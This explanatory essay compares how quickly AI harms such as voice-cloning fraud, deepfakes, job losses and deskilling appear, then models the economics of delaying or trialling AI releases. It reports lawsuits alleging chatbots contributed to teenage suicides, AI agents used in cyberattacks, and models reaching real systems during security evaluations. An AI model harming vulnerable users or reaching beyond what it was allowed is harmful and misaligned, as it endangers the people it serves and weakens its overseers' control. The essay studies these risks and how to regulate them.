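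A public voice-cloning tool also attracted abuse within about a week. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice generator to the public on 23 January 2023, and a week later it reported a growing number of misuse cases, many of them cloned celebrity voices reading hateful text. Fraud with cloned voices goes back further. In 2019 an insurer described how criminals had apparently imitated a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy firm. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fake.

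It is hard to know how common voice-cloning fraud is. A phone call usually leaves no recording, so a victim often can't tell whether the caller used AI or was just a good mimic. Criminals were impersonating relatives and bosses long before they could clone voices, and some of what people now call AI fraud would have happened anyway.

The most serious allegations of harm to individuals concern chatbots and suicide. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death, which came about seven months after he started using ChatGPT. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. These harms took longer to appear than the deepfakes, and the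 public learned of them only when families went to court.

No court has settled what caused these deaths. OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case and argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed the teenager to seek help. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including Setzer's, so those cases will not produce a verdict. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been at risk without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful. The estimate indicates how many vulnerable people depend on ChatGPT working well, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT made things worse.

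### Jobs, company and skill

The slow harms are harder to attribute than the fast ones. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts. Employers first blamed AI for a noticeable number of cuts in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 they blamed it for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, and more have followed in 2026. For comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

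The count depends on what employers choose to tell the public. A company that overhired may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, and Oxford Economics suspected in January 2026 that some were doing this. Other firms may replace people with AI without saying so. The count also misses jobs that firms never filled, which may be the larger effect.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for that effect in the records of a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The relative decline among young workers remained after they controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, which weakens the simplest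 rival explanation, that technology companies were in trouble.

But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, software firms had overhired during the pandemic, and firms find it easiest to stop hiring young workers. The Danish study that found no average effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch counts against a large early effect, at least in Denmark. If AI is the cause, some of the damage will outlast any recovery in hiring. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned less for about ten years.

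AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, may harm their users in ways that take years to see. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried one. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 adults by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to a companion reduced loneliness for a short time, about as much as talking to another person did. Neither result shows how years of use affect young teenagers.

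Loss of skill can start within months, much sooner than most people would expect from a "slow" harm. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22 percent three months after. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. Nobody would have noticed it without comparing the records, and nobody knows yet whether the skill returns with practice.

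### Eight harms side by side

The table compares these harms on the properties that the word "fast" tends to hide.

| Harm | Onset time | Known scale | Reversibility | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by AI agents | Weeks after ARTEX's release | Hundreds of organisations targeted | Systems recover, leaked data does not | Clear in some campaigns, unclear in national totals |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Days after Grok's new feature | About 3 million images in 11 days | Copies persist | Near certain |
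| Voice-cloning fraud | Misuse within a week, date of first fraud unclear | Unknown | Money is hard to recover | Hard to prove in single cases |
| Chatbots and suicide | 7–10 months of use in two cases | At least nine lawsuits by the end of 2025 | None | Disputed |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | About six months after ChatGPT | About 55,000 announced US cuts in 2025 | Most people find other work | Employers' own account |
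| Weaker hiring of the young | Within three years | 13 percent relative fall in exposed jobs | Partial, with years of lower pay | Plausible, contested |
| Loneliness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Correlation only |
| Lost skills | About three months in one study | 19 doctors | Unknown | Plausible, one study |

The harms that appear fastest are also the easiest to blame on AI, partly because fewer other causes can intervene within a week of a tool's release than within three years. We should therefore expect to know more about fast harms than slow ones, even if the slow ones do more damage.

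These harms also did not clearly arrive before AI's first benefits. Support agents and Swedish radiologists gained as soon as they had the tools, about as quickly as criminals did. The difference is clearer in how long the effects take to become widespread. AI-assisted attacks went from the first reports of abuse to a nationally visible problem in about a year, whereas four years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about whether it has raised national productivity. This suggests that one kind of harm spreads faster than the benefits do. For most other harms, we have no measure of total damage to compare with the benefits.

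### The catastrophe that has not happened

By early December 2026, no AI system had caused mass deaths or a lasting economic collapse. The harms that Jones and Amodei fear most are still predictions, based on capability tests, expert judgement and analogy.

Test results are getting harder to dismiss. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. Such results are good evidence that a model has a dangerous skill, but weaker evidence of what attackers will achieve against an organisation whose staff are watching. They also don't show whether anyone capable of using the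 model wants to do so.

Experts have a mixed record, based on only one or two forecasts. The Five Eyes warning that AI would change hacking within months was about right. The NCSC had also forecast that AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027, and they did so by 2026. But both forecasts were about increases in kinds of attack that already happened every day. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks are rarer, and experts who predict common attacks well may not predict rare ones well.

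The closest analogy may be NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world within hours in 2017 without using AI. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The attack is strong evidence that digital harm can be sudden and global, but the damage was only about a hundredth of one percent of world output that year. To cause a catastrophe, an attack would have to last much longer, hit things that people cannot live without, or involve something other than computers, such as a biological virus.

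Four years without a catastrophe should reassure us only a little. The chance of going four years without one would be 96 percent if the annual risk were 1 percent, and still 66 percent if it were 10 percent. We can hardly tell a small risk from an alarming one with so short a record, and most of that record comes from models much weaker than those now in use.

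## What does a delay cost when benefits spread slowly?

The risk of an AI catastrophe is so uncertain that nobody can say how much a delay would reduce it. It is easier to work out the smallest reduction that would make a delay worthwhile, which depends on the benefits lost by waiting. Even if AI's benefits will take decades to arrive, a delay of a few months would still matter unless firms could go on preparing while they wait.

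### Ninety days, in numbers

An illustration with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new model would eventually bring a country benefits worth B a year, on top of what it gets from existing models. The benefits start at zero and build up as firms reorganise, so that t years after release they are

yearly benefit = B × (1 − e^(−λt))

The speed of diffusion is λ. If λ is 0.07, the country gets half of B after ten years, and if λ is 0.7, it gets half after one year. People also value a benefit less the later it comes. If its value falls by a rate r for each year of waiting, the whole future stream is worth

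present value = B × λ ÷ (r × (r + λ))

With r at 0.05 and λ at 0.07, this is almost 12 times B. Now suppose a delay of D years pushes the whole stream back by D. The stream loses about r × D of its value, so

cost of delay ≈ D × B × λ ÷ (r + λ)

A delay of 90 days, about as long as some of the waits now proposed in legislation, makes D about 0.25. The loss is then about 0.15 of one year's full benefit, or about 0.23 if diffusion were ten times faster.

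Slow diffusion therefore reduces the total loss from the delay by only about a third. The country loses little in any single year, but it reaches every later stage 90 days late, and the small losses add up over decades.

### Which clock a delay stops

The result is very different if firms keep retraining staff, cleaning up records and redesigning work with the models they already have. When the new model comes out, they are as far along as they would have been anyway. They lose only the benefits they would have had during the 90 days themselves:

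cost of delay ≈ B × λ × D² ÷ 2

When benefits spread slowly, the loss from a delay is about 0.002 of a year's benefit, nearly 70 times less than before. So the most important question is whether the delay postpones only the model's release or the whole process of learning to use it.

Suppose the delay might prevent a harm as bad as losing ten years of full benefit. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than the benefit it loses, measured in years of full benefit, divided by ten.

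| | Cost, in years of full benefit | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion, preparation stops | 0.15 | 1.5 percentage points |
| Slow diffusion, preparation continues | 0.002 | 0.02 percentage points |
| Fast diffusion, preparation stops | 0.23 | 2.3 percentage points |
| Fast diffusion, preparation continues | 0.02 | 0.2 percentage points |

If the new model would eventually add 1 percent to American GDP, or about $300 billion a year, the 90-day delay would cost about $44 billion if preparation stopped and $0.7 billion if it continued. The NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage. To be worth its cost, a $44 billion delay would have to prevent more than four such attacks, while a $0.7 billion delay would only have to make one of them about 7 percentage points less likely.

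Most American firms seem closer to the case where a delay loses little. Most of those that use AI have not yet reorganised around it, and they can do most of that work without the newest model. Software developers who switch to each new model within weeks would lose more, as would a firm whose plans depend on something only the new model can do, since it can't prepare without that model. If half of the preparation stopped, the loss would be about 0.07 of a year's benefit, roughly halfway between the two cases.

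A 90-day ban on hospitals' use of AI could therefore do far more harm than a 90-day hold on a new model, because the hospitals would stop learning how to use AI.

The loss from a delay may be small at first, but while preparation continues it grows with the square of the delay's length, so a one-year delay loses about 16 times as much as a 90-day delay. If the delay is long enough, firms will also run out of useful things to do with old models.

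### When waiting costs more

Delaying the release of a new AI model may also stop investment. A firm that knows the model will arrive in 90 days can plan around the delay, but one that fears the government will extend the delay may cancel its project. A fixed end date would therefore reduce the loss of investment, as long as firms believed the government would keep to it.

Rivals may ignore a delay, which would reduce its benefit. Suppose a delay would cut the probability of harm by 2 percentage points if every developer observed it, but developers who ignore it account for 60 percent of the risk. The cut is then only 0.8 points, which is too little to justify the delay if preparation stops and far more than enough if it continues. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns of a worse outcome than a smaller benefit, in which a pause may push the work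 underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

Some of the delayed benefits may be lives saved. About 170,000 people die every day. If a new model eventually led to medicines that prevented 1 percent of those deaths, and a 90-day delay held all of the medicines back by 90 days, about 150,000 more people would die. It is quite plausible that the medicines would be held back by the full 90 days, because drug trials already under way would continue but researchers could not start testing drugs that only the new model could find. A government could reduce the number of deaths by letting medical researchers use the model early.

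A delay may also let unreleased capabilities build up and then arrive all at once. Bostrom argues that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, before people have had the chance to adapt to weaker systems. After a 90-day delay, the jump might be about one generation of models. After several years, it could be large enough to cancel the safety gained, because schools, hospitals and security teams would face all the new capabilities at the same time.

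### How much risk is growth worth?

The break-even figures treat a catastrophe as a loss of income, but the worst catastrophes would kill people, perhaps everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones says he made these risk figures up.

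Society should go on using the AI until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

The right side is 10. For Americans the left side is now about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The left side rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

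If γ is 1, the ratio reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the threshold would be 5 instead of 10. The ratio is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all in that case.

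In his second model, society takes the risk only once. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small gamble, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. In slides for an October talk, Jones (2025) described this as not needing "a 4th flat screen TV". Longer lives have no such limit in the model, so they can justify a larger gamble. Cancer and AI deaths both take away years of life, so Jones can compare the two risks directly.

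Caring more about the future does not always make people more cautious. If AI brings no medical gains, the extinction risk people would accept falls towards zero as they give the future more weight. But if AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because so many future people would live longer.

All of these figures assume that the benefits start immediately. If growth reached only 2.5 percent a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, Jones's formula with γ at 2 and no medical gains would lower the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9 percent to about 0.8 percent. Even 0.8 percent is generous, because it still assumes that the faster growth starts at once. If the benefits come slowly, the same reasoning supports much more caution about extinction.

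Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety work has lowered the risk, but he does not model this. In a rough calculation using his equations, with γ at 2, 10 percent growth and an initial risk of 1 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve death rates, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points.

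Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the original results. With the code corrected, some pause was best in certain cases.

The largest numbers in the table depend on a moral assumption that many people reject. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's risk of dying is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover, should accept less risk than the table suggests.

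### Buying safety with money or with time

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

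How much to spend also depends on whether spending works. Jones's rule is

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. With deliberately low values, the rule gives 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent. His main case assumes that the risk is 1 percent over ten years and that spending could remove half of it. This gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Halving the risk lowers the figure to 8.3 percent. In most of his simulations, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified even when future generations were given no weight. This was not worthwhile when the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it.

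These results depend heavily on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured. Jones's own proposal, in his February 2026 slides, is more modest. He calls spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, easy to justify, and suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety work because AI companies do not bear the full cost of the risks they create.

A delay is another way to pay for safety. The 90 days that cost $44 billion in the earlier illustration would use up almost half of Jones's yearly budget, while the $0.7 billion version would use less than 1 percent of it. But a delay is worth its cost only if researchers use it to test and repair the model, or if others use it to fix weaknesses that attackers could exploit. In economic models where regulators learn about the risk as time passes, that learning is a further reason to wait.

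### Can faster growth be safer?

The discussion so far has assumed that a world without AI would be safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist, so a society that stopped all technological progress would face the same risk of catastrophe every year until one happened.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing one. State risk builds up over time, like the danger of driving through a bad neighbourhood, so moving faster reduces the total. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect risk to rise and then fall as societies grow richer, as some kinds of pollution have. In their example, the yearly risk is now about 0.1 percent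 and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

Faster progress may not reduce transition risk. If every experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If running several at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, going faster can increase the total risk. Building a powerful AI with unknown effects is largely a transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner list it as one in their January 2025 slides.

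In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Web Smith, in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), took this as a case against slowing down in general, writing that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies and depends on governments responding well. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so speeding up technology makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. That is close to the worry that AI is improving faster than institutions can respond.

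Their result also concerns changing the speed of all technology together. Delaying one AI model while vaccines, sensors and security software keep improving is a different policy, and could lower the total risk. Even a complete freeze would add little danger if it were short. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, 90 extra days add about 0.025 percentage points. The argument is a strong one against stopping progress for good, but it gives little reason to reject a delay of a few months that achieves some safety.

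### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom makes the strongest case for hurrying, though he also finds a use for a pause. His paper counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years, so launching it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

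Slow benefits hardly change this answer. If the new medicine took 20 years to arrive after launch, and people kept dying at today's rate until then, the 97 percent would fall only to about 95 percent. A 20-year wait is short compared with 1,400 years of life, and each year of delay in launching would still push the medicine back by a year.

If safety research lowers the risk over time, however, it can pay to wait. In Bostrom's simplest model, people should wait as long as another year of research reduces the risk by more than the chance of dying that year, which is about 2.5 percent. (People who would not survive the launch do not count fully, so the exact threshold is a little lower.) The best waiting time is

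waiting time = (1 ÷ s) × ln(p × (m + s) ÷ (m − n))

Here p is the initial risk, s is the rate at which research reduces it, and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives no wait for an initial risk of 5 percent, a wait of about eight months for 20 percent, and about nine years for 50 percent.

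Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research goes at a steady pace. He expects it to go fastest just after a company builds the system, before launch, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be longer for systems that keep failing tests.

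Most of this depends on lives becoming vastly longer. If AI brings only modest medical gains, which is what current evidence supports, there is much less reason to hurry. The analysis also leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, and Bostrom acknowledges in a forum post that a full assessment would have to weigh other factors. People who are old or ill would gain most from an early launch, whereas the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

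Bostrom is less sure that anyone could carry out a good pause. He lists 14 ways a pause could go wrong, including a recession, a secret military programme and a short moratorium that becomes permanent. He worries least about a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it would end automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months, so a longer pause would need competitors to agree to wait too.

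## Should regulators wait to learn, or learn from use?

A delay is worth more if people learn something from it. They can sometimes learn about a technology's dangers over time through research and testing, which economists call learning by waiting. But if a danger shows up only when people use the technology, they have to learn by doing, and a delay would postpone the benefits without teaching them about the danger.

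David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a dilemma for regulators in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then firms have invested in the technology, people have arranged their lives around it, and those who profit from it resist change.

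History shows that governments often control technology, so the Collingridge dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains some of the successes. A new product often does harm in a familiar way, so regulators can predict the harm without much experience of the product. A new engine, for example, emits pollutants that scientists understand. Nuclear accidents and plane crashes are harder to predict, but a small number of expert organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of safety. Regulation has been much harder when a technology caused harm in a way scientists had not yet discovered, as CFCs did. It is also hard when one name covers many different activities. The article gives AI as an example, since a rule aimed at "AI" in general can easily miss risky uses and restrict harmless ones.

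The article also observes that a technology's benefits tend to come immediately and its harms later, the opposite of what Jones and others fear from AI. Early harms should ease the dilemma, because regulators learn of them before whole industries depend on the technology. But AI can also escape control early. The attack tool ARTEX, for example, kept spreading after GitHub removed it.

For harms that spread like this, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that acting early with little information can be better than acting later with more. They compare it to closing borders during a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. The comparison leaves out diseases that turn out to be mild, for which closing borders early would have been a waste.

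Collingridge's own answer was that societies should keep their options open by choosing technologies whose faults they could correct and by not depending on any single technology. A system of many small units, for instance, is easier to change than a few large plants. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments.

### What an open choice is worth

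In 1974 economists found a way to put a value on keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that destroy something irreplaceable, and Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest's species might be worth, perhaps to medicine. If it leaves the forest standing, it can still clear it later, but it can't undo the decision once the forest is gone.

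Option value is the expected gain from being able to decide after learning more. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse, and there is some prospect of learning more.

Irreversible actions can still be justified after accounting for option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the original paper's conclusion that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people should then weigh against the costs as usual. The reduction may be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, option value justified saving more forest, but it mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly.

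### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. In each of two periods, using it gains 10 if it is good and loses 30 if it is bad. These numbers are invented, and a gain in the second period counts as much as one in the first. One period of use gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average.

First, suppose that nobody can undo adoption, and that the regulator learns whether the technology is good after one period, whether or not anyone uses it. Adopting now yields 2 in each period, or 4 in total. Waiting yields nothing in the first period, but in the second the regulator allows the technology only if it is good, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8. The option value of waiting is therefore 8 − 4 = 4.

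Now suppose that people can find out whether the technology is good or bad only by using it, but can stop using it later. Adopting now yields 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, because users drop the technology if it is bad, for a total of 10. The regulator learns nothing by waiting, so waiting yields only the 2 from adopting a period late.

If only use shows whether a technology is good, and users can't go back, a small trial does best. Suppose a tenth of the users try the technology. In the first period they gain 0.2 on average. In the second, everyone adopts it if it is good, which adds 8 on average. If it is bad, the original tenth are stuck with it, which loses 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. The total is 7.6, compared with 4 for adopting everywhere at once.

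So far the bad technology has done its damage gradually, giving users time to stop. Suppose instead that it causes a single loss of 60 at first use and no further damage. Adopting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 whether or not users can go back, because they learn that the technology is bad only after all the harm is done.

| How the truth comes out | Type of harm | Adopt now | Wait one period | Trial by a tenth of users |
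|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Gradual, irreversible use | 4 | **8** | 7.6 |
| With time | Gradual, reversible use | **10** | 8 | 8.2 |
| Only through use | Gradual, irreversible use | 4 | 2 | **7.6** |
| Only through use | Gradual, reversible use | **10** | 2 | 8.2 |
| With time | One loss at first use | 4 | **8** | 7.6 |
| Only through use | One loss at first use | 4 | 0 | **7.6** |

The last row is zero on the assumption that a regulator who has learned nothing never allows the technology, since one period of use would lose 4 on average.

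The trial looks good in the last two rows only because its loss is a tenth as large. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty medical device, but a virus that escapes from a small experiment can infect as many people as one from a large experiment. If the trial risked the full loss of 60, it would be worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 60 = −3.2, so nobody should run it.

Testing without use would then be the only safe way to learn. Suppose the regulator delays the technology for one period to test it, and the test catches only some bad technologies. The delay loses 0.8 × 10 = 8. It gains 0.2 × 60 = 12 multiplied by the share of bad technologies that the test catches, so it is worthwhile only if the test catches more than two thirds of them.

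Slow benefits make this condition much easier to meet. Suppose the technology will last for many periods and a good one yields a gain of only 1 in the first, because firms are still reorganising. A delay then loses 0.8, and a test that caught 7 percent of bad technologies would justify the delay. As with the 90-day delay, this holds only if firms keep preparing during the delay.

### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

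The example has one decision and two periods, whereas in four recent economic models AI use grows gradually. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about learning, which explain much of the disagreement between their conclusions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, no matter how widely people use the technology. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may be prone to a disaster, which would happen at a random time. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how productive the new technology has become. As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that none will.

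A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output now > chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Here the chance of disaster is per year, given what people believe at the time. If every sector could switch back, the right side would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. So the only reason to delay in this model is that some sectors may be unable to switch back.

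Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 percent chance that the technology is prone to disaster. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with damage worth one to five times their output. Under the best policy, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

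Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows along with productivity, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Under the formula, with the paper's numbers, the first sectors can still adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors wait longer.

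The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with productivity. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since an AI system that is better at programming is also better at hacking, but less plausible for a hospital tool that misses cases of sepsis, because a more capable tool should miss fewer.

The wait is also long because the estimated risk falls slowly when no disaster occurs. In this model, four years without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is prone to one from 20 percent to about 17 percent, and 20 years lower it to 8 percent.

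Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, social media companies might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and harms democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know the damage in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can still improve on no regulation. It lets low-risk sectors adopt when they choose and keeps high-risk ones from using the technology until a set date.

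They acknowledge that early use may in practice create risks or help people learn, and that nobody knows the right values for their numbers.

### The case for using it sooner

Many developers believe that people can learn about AI's risks only by using it. In a 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the risks were real but said the only way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn". Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out when this reasoning holds.

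Gans assumes that the probability of a harm becoming visible equals the share of possible users who adopt the AI system. If half of them adopt a harmful system, the regulator has a 50 percent chance of finding out before the next period. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best amount of early use, compared with a case where no one learns anything.

| | Users can go back | Users can't go back |
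|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | More early use | Less if the regulator was optimistic, more if somewhat pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Less if the regulator was optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

In the two-period example, without learning, the technology is worth using only if the chance that it is bad is below 25 percent. If use reveals whether it is bad and users can go back, a regulator should accept a chance of up to 40 percent, because users can avoid a second bad period after seeing the first.

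If users can't go back, Gans's assumption about learning makes small trials much less attractive. Under that assumption, a trial by a tenth of users has only a one in ten chance of exposing a bad technology, so its value falls from 7.6 to about 2.7, less than the 4 from adopting everywhere at once. The best plan is for two thirds of users to start, which is worth about 4.7. Fisher and Hanemann raised the same question in 1985 when they asked how much development people need before they learn anything. Drilling one exploratory well can show whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but they thought people could usually find out about environmental damage through separate research, without developing the land.

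Research works well for some kinds of AI and badly for others. Gans points out that regulators already test drugs and building materials before sale, and could do the same for AI in those fields. Laboratory tests are less informative when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. In schools, for example, generative AI might first weaken students' motivation and make their work harder to assess, and later offer them personal tuition. Testing the software could not show which effect would be larger.

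Gans treats harm as something that continues for as long as people use the technology, so a regulator who spots it can stop most of it. Neither a single catastrophic loss nor a latent harm fits this description. Wider early use of asbestos, for example, would not have made the resulting disease develop faster.

### Trial first, then approval

A regulator might prefer to make developers pay for the harm they do and let them decide when to release their products. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) explains why this may not work. Developers tend to be more optimistic than everyone else about their own products. A developer who is sure that an AI system is harmless expects to pay nothing under a liability law, so the law doesn't slow the release. A developer also can't pay in full for a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

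The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on the harm it expects. But the tax would lead to the right size of trial only if it corrected for each developer's optimism, which the government can't observe. Developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, since optimists would pay a higher tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the scale of use directly, in two stages. If the risk is low, the developer may release the system at once. If not, the developer must first test it on a limited number of people. The regulator then uses the results to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. The best number of testers is

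testers = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

N is the number of potential users and κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something. Λ is the expected value of what people learn, divided by the expected harm from exposing them early. When α is low, a few testers reveal a lot. The number of testers never needs to exceed κ.

Suppose α is 0.5, Λ is 0.1 and κ is a tenth of the population. The regulator should then test the system on 2.5 percent of the population, which gives an even chance of learning something. A developer who is more optimistic and ignores most of the harm to others has a higher Λ. If the developer's Λ is twice the regulator's, the developer would want four times as many testers.

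The plan's success is measured using society's beliefs about the risk. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developers are right, the rules hold back good products. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the system completely after the trial. That is possible for a system running on a company's own computers, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

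Guerreiro and colleagues count red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, as a form of trial. It may be the most important kind for AI misuse, because supervised tests rarely include criminals. A trial with carefully chosen users could show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice but reveal almost nothing about how hackers would use it.

### A limit that rises with knowledge

The regulator may not know whether developers learn from use, from research or from both. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo designed a rule for this situation in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm increases the scale of a technology step by step and can never reduce it. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if the technology succeeds or suffer less if it fails.

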